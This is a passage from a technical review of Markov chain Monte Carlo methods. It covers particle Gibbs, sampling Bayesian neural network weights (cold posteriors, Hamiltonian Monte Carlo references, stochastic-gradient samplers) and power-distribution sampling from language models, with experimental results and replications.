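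Particle Gibbs keeps the current path as one of the particles, runs the filter around it, and chooses a new path from those that survive. Because the filter repeatedly redraws the particles, most survivors descend from the same few early ones, so the early part of the path seldom changes. Ancestor sampling addresses this by letting the kept path join a different past at each step, much as backward sampling does in an HMM. Fearnhead and Sherlock cite a proof that, with ancestor sampling and a fixed number of particles, the number of iterations needs to grow only logarithmically with the length of the data.

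These methods handle long sequences well but high-dimensional states less well. The particles must land near plausible states at every step, and the number of particles needed typically grows exponentially with the dimension of the state. Each step of the filter relies on basic importance sampling, which Fearnhead and Sherlock consider practical only up to about ten dimensions.

### How far the comparison generalises

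The comparison is strong evidence against updating every unknown separately without regard to the model's structure. Forward filtering and backward sampling is an exact form of Bayesian inference, so its success doesn't count against Bayesian methods. The algorithm uses structure that a local chain ignores, as elimination does on the parity equations. HMMs are the more persuasive example because people use them in practice.

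The measured speed-ups range from none for the orchids to nearly 1,000-fold for the geese, so they do not support a general figure for how much MCMC loses. The geese figure also depends on repeated records and on how the sampler groups the parameters. HMMs are a favourable sample of models for exact algorithms, because statisticians use them partly because the recursion exists and often simplify a problem until it fits.

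When a machine has to build its own models, it matters whether a person or software finds the structure. Leonard Baum and his colleagues worked out the recursions for HMMs by hand in the 1960s, and in Turek's experiments a person decided to marginalise the hidden states. But NIMBLE found the groups of correlated parameters automatically. It found seven groups for the geese, which Turek and colleagues doubt a user would have discovered. Software can also detect a chain in a model's graph and choose the exact algorithm for it.

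Automatic detection of structure helps only if the model has that structure. A model of a room full of people forms a chain in time, but its state at each moment includes every person's position, beliefs and intentions. That state has far too many possible values to list in a table and too many dimensions for a basic particle filter. An efficient sampler would also have to exploit structure within each moment, such as the fact that some people barely affect each other.

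## Experiments on sampling the weights of neural networks

Exact sampling works for a hidden Markov model because each unknown interacts directly with only a few others. In a neural network, nearly every weight affects every prediction, so the weights lack this structure and are a hard test for general-purpose Markov chains. The test is relevant to AI because neural networks underlie today's most capable AI systems.

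A Bayesian neural network has a posterior distribution over its weights $\theta$ rather than a single setting. The prior is usually an independent Gaussian for each weight, and the likelihood is the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ assigns to the training labels. Ordinary training searches for one setting with a high posterior density, while a Bayesian samples many settings and averages their predictions.

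Suppose ten sampled networks each assign a 99% probability that a clear photograph shows a cat. For a blurred photograph, five give 95% and the other five give 15%. The average is 55%, which reflects the disagreement, whereas any single network's prediction would have looked fairly confident.

### Copies of the same network

The output of a network with one hidden layer of $h$ units is

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{h} v_j\, \sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j),$$

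where $\sigma$ is a fixed non-linear function. Exchanging all the weights of two hidden units only reorders the sum, so the output stays the same for every input. The prior density stays the same too, because the prior treats all hidden units alike. With 50 hidden units, each setting has $50!$ equivalent copies, about $3 \times 10^{64}$. If $\sigma$ is antisymmetric, like the hyperbolic tangent, flipping the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights also changes nothing, which adds a factor of $2^{50}$.

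Every hidden unit has the same average weights across all these copies. A network built from the posterior mean weights would therefore have 50 identical hidden units and could compute only what a network with one hidden unit can.

Convergence checks on individual weights can raise false alarms, because two chains can settle in different copies of the same solution and disagree about nearly every weight while making identical predictions. Comparing predictions is more informative, since those are what the user wants.

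### Gradients from part of the data

Each Langevin or Hamiltonian step uses the gradient of the log posterior, which is a sum over all the training examples. With 50,000 images, a single step takes a full pass through the data. Stochastic-gradient MCMC estimates the sum from a small random batch $B$, as ordinary training does:

$$\nabla \log p(\theta \mid D) \approx \nabla \log p(\theta) + \frac{n}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \nabla \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta).$$

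Here $n$ is the number of training examples and $y_i$ is the label of input $x_i$. The estimate is right on average, but its noise changes the distribution the chain settles on. These methods usually also skip the accept-or-reject step, which would need the full data, so the error from taking finite steps remains.

A simple case shows the size of the problem. Suppose the only unknown is the mean of 50,000 measurements with a standard deviation of 1, and the prior is flat. If we measure the unknown in units of its posterior standard deviation, a batch of 100 gives a gradient with noise variance $50{,}000/100 = 500$. A Langevin chain with step size $\epsilon$ then settles on a variance that is too large by a factor of

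$$\frac{1 + 500\,\epsilon^2/4}{1 - \epsilon^2/4}.$$

The table counts passes through the data until the chain's correlation with its starting point falls to about 37%.

| Gradient | Step size | Passes through the data | Variance relative to the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 measurements | 0.1 | 200 | 1.003 |
| Batches of 100 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.26 |
| Batches of 100 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.013 |

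Small steps nearly eliminate the bias, but they also use up most of the saving.

In a real network, mini-batch gradient noise differs between weights and changes as the chain moves. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, studied this for a sampler that moves through weight space at constant speed and changes only its direction. They proved that, in continuous time, noise of equal strength in all directions does not change the target distribution, while uneven noise generally does. On a 10-dimensional test distribution, the sampler's error rose from 0.003 with even noise to 0.502 with correlated noise. Rescaling each coordinate by an estimate of its noise reduced the error to 0.055. This correction needs little enough computation to be used on large networks, but it ignores correlations between weights.

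### The cold posterior finding

In 2020, an experiment cast doubt on whether accurate sampling was even desirable. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, used stochastic-gradient MCMC on two networks. One was ResNet-20, an image classifier, on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. The other, a CNN-LSTM, judged whether film reviews from the website IMDB were positive. They sampled from

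$$p_T(\theta \mid D) \propto \bigl[p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)\bigr]^{1/T},$$

where $T$ is a temperature and $T = 1$ gives the ordinary posterior. At that temperature, the averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained in the usual way. Lower temperatures, which concentrate the distribution around its peaks, gave much better results. For the images, the advantage persisted all the way down to $T = 0.0001$. For the reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

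A posterior with $T$ below 1 is called a cold posterior. Setting $T = 0.01$ amounts to counting every film review 100 times, which Bayes' rule does not allow. Wenzel and colleagues checked whether an inaccurate sampler was the cause. On small networks with synthetic data, their method agreed closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and both did best at $T = 1$. They also asked "what is the use of more accurate approximations?" if the true posterior predicts badly.

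### Sixty million passes through the data

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the same kinds of network, with full gradients and an accept-or-reject step. They ran it on 512 of Google's TPU chips to produce a reference for judging methods that need less computation, and did not claim that it was practical.

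The amount of computation depends on the length of each trajectory. For a Gaussian with standard deviation $\alpha$, Neal's puck oscillates with period $2\pi\alpha$. After a quarter of a period, its position depends only on its random starting momentum, so the new sample is independent of the old one. Izmailov and colleagues assumed that the prior sets the scale of the posterior and simulated each trajectory for a time of $\pi\alpha/2$. With a prior variance $\alpha^2$ of 1/5 and a step size of $10^{-5}$, each trajectory takes 70,248 steps, and each step requires a pass through 40,960 images. Running three chains of 290 samples each, including the 50 discarded from each chain, takes about 61 million passes.

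The chains agreed much better in their predictions than in their weights. The convergence statistic $\hat{R}$ was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB, but very large for some weights. Vehtari and colleagues recommend a stricter cutoff than 1.1. Even so, for a fixed amount of computation, two or three chains predicted only slightly better than one. A single chain evidently reached networks with quite varied predictions.

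The table compares these predictions with those of methods that need less computation on CIFAR-10. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of networks trained separately from different random starting points. Mean-field variational inference fits an independent Gaussian to each weight. "Agreement" is the share of test images for which a method and the Hamiltonian reference give the same most probable label.

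| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with reference | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, one chain against the other two | 89.6% | 94.0% | 70.9% |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin | 89.3% | 91.5% | 78.8% |
| Stochastic-gradient Hamiltonian, cyclical step sizes | 89.6% | 92.7% | 76.4% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 75.4% |
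| Single trained network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% |

Averaging over the posterior clearly beat a single network on ordinary test images. But the more faithful sampler, despite using enormous computation, was barely more accurate than stochastic-gradient sampling, and it did much worse when the images contained noise, blur or other corruptions.

One plausible cause of that failure is weights that the training data do not constrain. If a pixel is always black in training, the weights attached to it are as spread out in the posterior as in the prior. When corruption lights up that pixel, those random weights disturb the prediction. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights would have shrunk them towards zero. This result weakens a major argument for Bayesian methods, that they should cope better with situations absent from the training data. The prior may be at fault, but a better sampler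 would not fix the problem.

### Explanations for cold posteriors

Izmailov and colleagues found little sign of the cold posterior effect. With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the film reviews, $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy and likelihood of the temperatures they tried. They also reran Wenzel's code on images and traced the effect largely to data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of each image. The effect disappeared when they turned augmentation off. The altered copies supply extra evidence that is left out of the standard likelihood, and a lower temperature partly makes up for this.

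Augmentation does not fully explain the effect, though. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, cite work by Nabarro and colleagues in which the effect persisted even when the model accounted for augmentation properly. Their own experiments used three image datasets without augmentation, at temperatures down to $10^{-7}$. Cooling helped mean-field variational inference a great deal, but had less effect on methods that train a group of networks and push them apart. Changing the shape of the prior made little difference. They did not test MCMC, so these results concern approximations to the posterior. The results show that a benefit from cooling can come from the approximation, so it is not necessarily evidence of a fault in the posterior itself.

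The likelihood may also be at fault. If a dataset includes an image only when three people independently gave it the same label, that label carries roughly as much evidence as three labels, but a standard likelihood counts it once.

A temperature can also stand in for a different model. In regression with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, raising the likelihood to the power $1/T$ gives

$$\left[e^{-(y - f(x))^2/2\sigma^2}\right]^{1/T} = e^{-(y - f(x))^2/2T\sigma^2},$$

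which is the likelihood for noise of variance $T\sigma^2$. A Gaussian prior's variance shrinks by the same factor. Setting $T = 0.01$ is therefore the same as assuming a tenth of the original noise and a prior a tenth as wide. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues more generally that cold posteriors are proper posteriors under a different prior and likelihood, and that cooling helps when the original posterior fits the data too loosely.

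These explanations are compatible, and together they answer much of Wenzel's challenge. A cold posterior that predicts better does not count against Bayesian inference if the original model was wrong about the noise. But accurate sampling has limited value until the model is right. Choosing $T$ by its performance on held-out data is a way to repair the model without understanding what was wrong.

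### Sampling at the price of training

By 2026, sampling took far less compute than in Izmailov's experiment. Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Position* that sampling now takes about as long as training, whereas older methods and software took 10 or 100 times longer. This excludes the time needed to find a good starting point for each chain, usually a trained network. With that time included, running ten chains takes about as long as training 20 networks, or twice as long as training a deep ensemble of ten.

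They support the argument with results from several groups. The first two networks in the table come from Sommer and colleagues, the third from Paulin and colleagues (2025), and the last from Duffield and colleagues (2025), who sampled 218 million of the 8 billion weights in the language model Llama 3.

| Network | Weights sampled | Measure | Comparison method | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | Average log probability of the correct label | −0.30 (deep ensemble) | −0.26 |
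| | | Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Vision transformer | 22 million | Average log probability of the correct label | −0.99 (deep ensemble) | −0.77 |
| | | Accuracy | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network | 73 million | Average log probability of the correct label | −0.56 (averaged weights) | −0.31 |
| | | Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| Llama 3 | 218 million | Detection of unfamiliar inputs (1 is perfect) | 0.80 (ordinary training) | 0.95 |
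| | | Loss on English text (lower is better) | 4.20 | 4.40 |

Sampling mainly improves how well the predicted probabilities match the outcomes. For the vision transformer, the typical probability given to the correct label rises from $e^{-0.99} = 0.37$ to $e^{-0.77} = 0.46$, with no change in accuracy. For Llama 3, sampling is much better at detecting unfamiliar inputs but worse at predicting English. If the loss is in natural logarithms per token, the 0.20 difference in loss means about 18% less probability for each correct token. Sommer and Rügamer's own table therefore does not support their claim that sampling "consistently" matches or beats strong alternatives.

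The baselines also differ in strength. The two smaller networks were compared with deep ensembles, but the wide network was compared only with a single set of averaged weights, and Llama 3 only with an ordinarily trained model. In the last two cases, some of the gain may come simply from averaging the predictions of several networks. None of the measures tests whether the samples came from the posterior.

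Sommer and Rügamer concede that nobody can guarantee convergence for networks of this size within a realistic budget, and they call sampling an approximate method. They also say that sampling billions of weights is infeasible for most practitioners, though they point out that most cannot afford to train that many either. For large language models, they recommend sampling a small part of the network and leaving the rest fixed. They say the benefits for open-ended text generation are unclear, because many continuations can be reasonable even when no uncertainty about the weights remains.

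### The cost of prediction

Even if drawing samples took no computation, using them would take a lot, because each new input has to go through every sampled network. Ten chains of 1,000 samples require 10,000 evaluations per prediction, or 1,000 on each of ten processors. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that predictions from recent Bayesian neural networks can take up to 1,000 times as long as those from an ordinary network, even with parallel computation. For an AI system with many users, this could matter far more than the computation needed for training.

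Storing the samples also takes a lot of memory. A thousand copies of ResNet-18 take up about 45 gigabytes at four bytes per weight. A thousand copies of the 218 million sampled weights of Llama 3 would take up about 436 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

About a hundred independent samples are often enough to estimate an average, but finding rare possibilities can take many more. Suppose networks that recognise some danger make up 1% of the posterior. A set of 30 independent samples would contain none of them 74% of the time.

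Sommer and Rügamer recommend storing all the samples and then compressing them into a smaller set suited to the task, because keeping only every tenth sample, for example, discards useful samples along with redundant ones. They consider compression as important for adoption as the sampling itself. But a compressed set that preserves average predictions on familiar inputs may lose the rare networks whose predictions would have differed on unfamiliar inputs.

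### Chains that looked settled

Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026) tested sampling more strictly, on smaller problems, in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*. Their networks typically had 200 units per layer and up to about ten layers, with hundreds to about a thousand training examples. Each chain produced around ten million network samples. For networks with about a million weights, independent chains agreed on the posterior, including the distribution of predictions for individual test images. Extrapolating from these runs, the physicists expect sampling to be feasible for networks with 10,000 units per layer and 10,000 training examples.

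They also found that chains could look settled before they were, in networks with six or more hidden layers, 2.5 training examples per unit of width and very little assumed noise in the labels. Training and test errors levelled off, in some runs for millions of updates, then suddenly dropped to a lower level. No chain returned to the old level. Langevin, Hamiltonian and random-walk samplers all ended at the same level, so the drop was not an artefact of one algorithm's step size. The drop became more pronounced in larger networks.

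Stopping early would have been especially misleading here because the values on the plateau matched the theory that Baglioni and colleagues were testing. A researcher could have seen steady chains, agreement between samplers and a match with theory, and still have reported the wrong answer. The lower level may not be final either. The cause of this pattern is unknown, though a free energy barrier of the kind Bandeira and colleagues studied would produce it.

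The physicists conclude that sampling is feasible enough to be scientifically useful, but that researchers can't assume the chains will converge. This supports Sommer and Rügamer's argument that sampling takes a manageable amount of computation, but weakens their argument that it is reliable. Sommer and Rügamer's chains would be much too short to reveal a plateau lasting millions of updates. Starting from trained networks might avoid such a plateau, since the error is already low, but it makes the result depend on where training ended.

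### The posterior or its neighbourhoods

If ten short chains start from ten trained networks and each stays near its starting point, every neighbourhood contributes a tenth of the samples, whatever its true share of the posterior. The proportions reflect how often training leads to each region, and training is not designed to reach regions in proportion to their posterior probability.

The error can be huge. If two regions in a network with a million weights have the same shape and peak density, but one is 0.001% narrower in every direction, its volume, and so its probability, is only $0.99999^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or about 1/22,000, of the other's. Starting one chain in each region would give them equal weight. Longer chains would correct this only if they could move between the regions.

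There is some evidence that such routes exist. When Izmailov and colleagues plotted the posterior density on a plane through three samples from one chain, the samples appeared to lie on separate peaks, so the chain must have moved between them through other dimensions. *Walking on the Fiber* (Reichlin, Vasco and Kragic, 2025) builds on the same idea that good networks form a connected surface of much lower dimension than the full weight space. Its method starts from one trained network, pushes copies in random directions and uses gradient descent to bring them back to low error. But the method spreads probability evenly along each path, so the probability it gives each network is a modelling choice.

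A connected region also helps little if the chain stops before crossing it. Izmailov's chains took 70,248 gradient steps per sample, whereas an entire run of the chains that Sommer and Rügamer recommend takes about as long as training the network. Sommer and Rügamer describe sampling paths in large networks as localised, which is why they want many chains in parallel. On present evidence, short chains sample neighbourhoods of the posterior, but nobody has shown that they sample them in the right proportions.

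Sampling the neighbourhood of one trained solution can still improve predictions. Sommer and Rügamer report results on a small regression problem about aerofoil noise, using a network with three hidden layers of 16 units. One chain of 1,000 samples predicted as well as a deep ensemble of 35 networks and took less time. The networks in the neighbourhood evidently differ enough for averaging to help.

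Deep ensembles, by contrast, explore many regions but keep only one network from each, so they ignore the uncertainty within a region. In Izmailov's comparison, an ensemble of 50 networks raised accuracy from 83.4% to 88.5% and agreed with the Hamiltonian reference as often as Langevin sampling did, even though ensembles don't try to sample from the posterior. Related methods that train networks together and push them apart were also the strongest in Cheng's experiments. An ensemble provides most of the benefit of sampling with ordinary training tools if the aim is to classify familiar images and have some idea of when the answer is doubtful.

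The size of an ensemble limits how small a nonzero probability it can assign to a hypothesis. With 50 equally weighted members, a hypothesis that only one of them represents gets 2%, whether its posterior probability is 10% or one in a million. Short chains provide more samples but also have trouble estimating the relative weights of distant regions. Such errors have little effect on average accuracy and log-likelihood, but a machine deciding whether to take a small risk of disaster would depend on these probabilities.

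## Experiments on sampling from language models with Markov chains

The unknowns can also be the text that a network writes, with its weights fixed. A language model takes the text so far and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The probability of an answer $x$ with $T$ tokens is the product

$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the question and all tokens before position $t$. To sample an answer, a computer draws one token, appends it and repeats. Every answer is an exact, independent draw, so nothing has to converge.

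Sampling is no longer this easy when we reweight whole answers, for instance by a score that depends on how they end. The correct probability of the first token then depends on the scores of all the answers that could follow it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{3000}$ possible answers of 600 tokens. In hidden Markov models, forward filtering avoids summing over every path separately by merging all paths that reach the same state. A language model's predictions can depend on every earlier token, so no two beginnings can be merged.

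### The power distribution

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, chose a reweighting that needs only the model itself. The power distribution raises the probability of each whole answer to a power $\alpha > 1$ and renormalises:

$$\pi_\alpha(x) = \frac{p(x)^\alpha}{\sum_{x'} p(x')^\alpha}.$$

At $\alpha = 4$, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. The hope is that answers to which the model assigns higher probability are more often right.

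Lowering the temperature, a standard setting in language models, looks similar but gives a different distribution. A temperature of $1/\alpha$ raises the next-token probabilities to the power $\alpha$ and renormalises them at every step. Suppose a model can write only four answers of two tokens each, and $\alpha = 2$.

| Answer | Language model | Temperature 1/2 | Power distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
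| ab | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| ba | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| bb | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| bc | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

The model starts with "a" 40% of the time and with "b" 60% of the time. Only one answer starts with "a", while three equally likely answers start with "b", so each of those has probability 0.2. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the probabilities of the first step, giving "a" a weight of 0.16 and "b" a weight of 0.36, which makes the most likely answer rarer than before. The power distribution squares the probabilities of whole answers, so "a" gets a weight of 0.16 and "b" gets only $3 \times 0.04 = 0.12$.

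The power distribution resembles a posterior because $p(x)^\alpha = p(x)\,p(x)^{\alpha-1}$, where the language model $p(x)$ acts as the prior and $p(x)^{\alpha-1}$ takes the place of the likelihood. But a likelihood depends on an observation, and this factor depends only on the probability the model already assigns to $x$. Sampling from the power distribution, even perfectly, is therefore not Bayesian inference. Conditioning on real evidence, such as a program passing its tests, would create the same kind of computational problem with a different weight, so experiments on the power distribution can still show how well a Markov chain handles reweighted text.

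Reinforcement learning, here meaning training a model to write answers that an automatic check marks as right, can have a target of the same form. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) explain in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that if training also penalises departures from the original model, the ideal result is a distribution proportional to $p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. A reward proportional to $\log p(x)$ gives the power distribution.

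### Metropolis–Hastings on text

Karan and Du's algorithm writes an answer in blocks of 192 tokens, up to a maximum of 3,072. It samples each new block at temperature $1/\alpha$, then tries ten times to revise everything written so far. In each attempt, it picks a position at random, keeps the text before it, rewrites the rest, and accepts or rejects the result using the Metropolis–Hastings rule, in which the normalising constant cancels. Working in blocks gives each stage a warmer start than revising a complete answer would.

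In the two-token example, suppose the chain is at "ba" and proposes "ab". The power distribution makes "ab" 4 times as likely as "ba", and low-temperature sampling proposes it 4/3 times as often. The acceptance ratio is $4 \div (4/3) = 3$, so the chain accepts the move. It would accept the reverse move one time in three.

Karan and Du tested the algorithm with $\alpha = 4$ on competition mathematics (MATH500), short programming tasks (HumanEval) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). They compared it with models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

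| Model | Benchmark | Standard sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
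| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| | GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

Without any training, power sampling came close to reinforcement learning on mathematics and beat it on programming. However, lowering the temperature alone accounts for most of the improvement over standard sampling in eight of the nine rows. The largest margin over reinforcement learning, 59.8 points for Phi-3.5-mini on HumanEval, is also partly due to reinforcement learning making the model worse at programming than it was before.

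The method generates about $NT/4B$ times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, where $N$ is the number of revision attempts per block, $B$ is the block size in tokens and $T$ is the length of the answer in tokens. For the average MATH500 answer of 679 tokens, this factor is 8.84. It is proportional to $T$, so it would be about 85 for an answer of 6,500 tokens with the same block size.

Accuracy rose by three or four points over the first two revision attempts, rose by at most the same amount again by the tenth, and then levelled off. As in the experiments of Baglioni and colleagues, this plateau is weak evidence of convergence.

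### Attempts to avoid slow mixing

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, replace the chain with a particle filter. It writes 64 answers side by side at temperature $1/\alpha$, and at each token multiplies an answer's weight by

$$\sum_v p(v \mid x_{<t})^\alpha,$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. This factor is close to 1 when the model is nearly sure what comes next and small when it is not. If the weights become too uneven, the filter redraws the 64 answers in proportion to them. Raising the power gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens slows the collapse of the weights, and improved accuracy on MATH500 by about two points.

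Power-SMC ran 7 to 40 times faster than Metropolis–Hastings on Qwen2.5-7B, and scored as well or better in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. It generates 64 tokens for each token of the final answer, but it is faster because a graphics processor can extend all 64 answers at once, whereas a Markov chain must finish one revision before it starts the next. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes a variant in which a 1-billion-parameter model drafts the tokens and an 8-billion-parameter model supplies the weights. This variant was 10% more accurate than ordinary sampling from the larger model.

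A method published in January 2026 by Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, needs neither a chain nor a population. They prove that the power distribution chooses its next token according to

$$\pi_\alpha(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{<t})^\alpha\, \zeta_t(x_t),$$

where $\zeta_t(x_t)$ is the average of $p(\text{continuation})^{\alpha-1}$ over the continuations that the model would write after $x_t$. In the two-token example, $\zeta$ is 1 for "a" and 1/3 for "b", which turns the low-temperature weights of 0.16 and 0.36 into the correct 0.16 and 0.12. The algorithm estimates $\zeta$ for a few likely tokens by writing several continuations of each. It takes 2.5 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary sampling and is more than ten times faster than Metropolis–Hastings.

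The weak point is the average over continuations, because a single continuation can dominate it. Suppose two continuations have log probabilities of −50 and −60. At $\alpha = 4$ their contributions differ by a factor of $e^{30}$, about $10^{13}$, so the more likely one alone determines the estimate. Talwar and colleagues point out that the log probabilities of real continuations can differ by hundreds, so the method effectively picks the token with the single most likely continuation. Ji and colleagues correct for the bias of small samples, but their guarantee is about how the error shrinks as the number of continuations grows, which helps little when one continuation dominates.

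Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a second paper titled *Reasoning with Sampling*, keep the Markov chain but change where it revises an answer. If the method of proof is settled at token 20 of 600, a random cut falls early enough to change it only about 3% of the time, so most revisions only reword the details. Their algorithm cuts more often where the model's uncertainty about the next token has just jumped, and it adjusts the acceptance rule to keep the target the same. When they rewrote MATH500 answers 16 times from such places, 63% of the final answers were distinct, compared with 47% from places with little or no jump. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) also uses the model's uncertainty to guide resampling.

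Zhou and colleagues prove that the number of steps grows with the number of real decisions in an answer, while random cuts can need a number of steps proportional to the answer's length. For a 3,000-token answer with five decisions, the first at token 10, this means on the order of 5 steps instead of 300. But the proof assumes that all possible answers are about equally probable, which excludes the deep bottlenecks that make chains exponentially slow.

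Parallel tempering uses the flatter distributions of simulated tempering, but runs a separate chain for each. In *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026) run chains at several powers $\alpha_1 < \dots < \alpha_K$ and let neighbours swap answers with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\; e^{(\alpha_{k+1} - \alpha_k)(\log p(x^{(k)}) - \log p(x^{(k+1)}))}\right\}.$$

If the flatter chain $k$ has found a more probable answer than the sharper chain $k+1$, the two chains always swap answers. The log probabilities are already known, so a swap doesn't require running the model again. Theodoropoulos and colleagues report substantial gains over single chains in mathematics, science and coding, and scores for the small model Qwen3.5-9B comparable to the published scores of frontier models.

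They also found an error in how the earlier algorithm handles answers that end early. A revision could shorten an answer, but later revisions ran only to the new length, so the chain could never lengthen it again. In a toy example where one-token answers should make up two thirds of the samples, the flawed chain eventually produces only one-token answers. The usual guarantee that Metropolis–Hastings converges to the target distribution therefore does not cover this implementation. The flaw probably had little effect on Karan and Du's scores, since their answers averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for the base model.

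### Repeating the experiments

Zhou and colleagues also reran Karan and Du's algorithm on the same three models, averaging over eight runs. They used a power of 5 on HumanEval and allowed longer answers on GPQA. The table shows the algorithm's gains over low-temperature sampling, in percentage points, in the original experiment and in the rerun.

| Model | MATH500, original and rerun | HumanEval, original and rerun | GPQA, original and rerun |
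|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 5.8, 4.8 | 6.1, 4.0 | 3.6, −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.8, 5.1 | 9.8, 2.5 | 1.5, −0.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.0, 3.8 | 14.7, 2.7 | 7.1, −0.7 |

The gain on mathematics held up well, the gain on programming shrank, and the gain on science questions disappeared. The science benchmark, GPQA, has only 198 questions, so a single run has a standard error of more than three points, which could account for much of the original improvement.

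The ranking of samplers did not hold up either. In Zhou and colleagues' own implementation, the particle filter beat Metropolis–Hastings with random cuts in only 8 of 20 settings. Cutting at uncertain tokens beat random cuts in all 20 settings, by 0.1 to 5.9 points.

Results were worse on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran Karan and Du's algorithm on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with answers of up to 8,192 tokens. Their standard sampling baseline used a temperature of 0.6, which is stronger than sampling at temperature 1. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. The table again gives the percentage of correct answers.

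| Model | Problems | Greedy decoding | Standard sampling | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | MATH500 | 71.80 | 71.10 | 73.45 | 84.37 |
| | AIME 2022–2024 | 11.11 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 18.13 |
| | AIME 2025 | 13.33 | 9.58 | 13.75 | 22.92 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | MATH500 | 74.60 | 75.98 | 78.53 | 89.26 |
| | AIME 2024 | 20.00 | 20.00 | 16.67 | 26.67 |
| | AIME 2025 | 23.33 | 20.83 | 20.42 | 26.25 |

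Power sampling raised the smaller model's score on AIME 2025 from 23 to 33 correct answers, out of 240 attempts at 30 problems. Greedy decoding did almost as well with a single pass. Over all 120 problems, power sampling averaged about 10.9%, while forcing each answer to begin with "Alright", as the model trained by reinforcement learning usually does, gave 13.2%.

The share of AIME answers that never reached a conclusion rose from 12.2% with standard sampling to 22.4% with power sampling, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. The target distribution may cause this directly. Once a text begins to repeat itself, each further token is easy to predict, so more repetition hardly lowers the text's probability.

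On MATH500, eight runs of the Markov chain solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once, compared with 408 for standard sampling. The chain made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve but did not increase the number it could solve. Zhou and colleagues report more positive results on hard problems, with random-cut Metropolis–Hastings beating low-temperature sampling on AIME 2026 for all five of their models, by 1.2 to 3.1 points. AIME 2026 has only 30 problems, so three points is about one problem, and neither result settles how well power sampling works on difficult mathematics.

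### Better answers without the right distribution

A sampler can raise accuracy without sampling from anything close to the power distribution, because any method that searches for probable answers will benefit if probable answers tend to be right. Talwar and colleagues present evidence that this happens. As they increased $\alpha$, a Metropolis–Hastings chain run for 400 steps behaved more and more like a hill climber, which accepts only changes that raise the probability.

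In Power-SMC, the effective sample size fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens, and the final 64 answers had only six distinct beginnings between them. The answers' probabilities hardly changed when Talwar and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from 1.5 to 4, although a correct sampler should shift towards more probable answers as $\alpha$ increases.

They then tried a plain search without importance weights, which writes 16 answers at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps and copies the four most probable. It came within one point of Power-SMC on MATH500 for all three models tested. On GPQA, it did worse than sampling at low temperature alone. Zhou and colleagues compared their chain with a simpler search, which writes many complete answers and picks the one with the highest average log probability per token. Given about the same number of tokens, their chain beat the low-temperature version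 of this search in five of six settings. Revising an answer seems more efficient than starting over each time, but a search can be efficient without returning answers in the right proportions.

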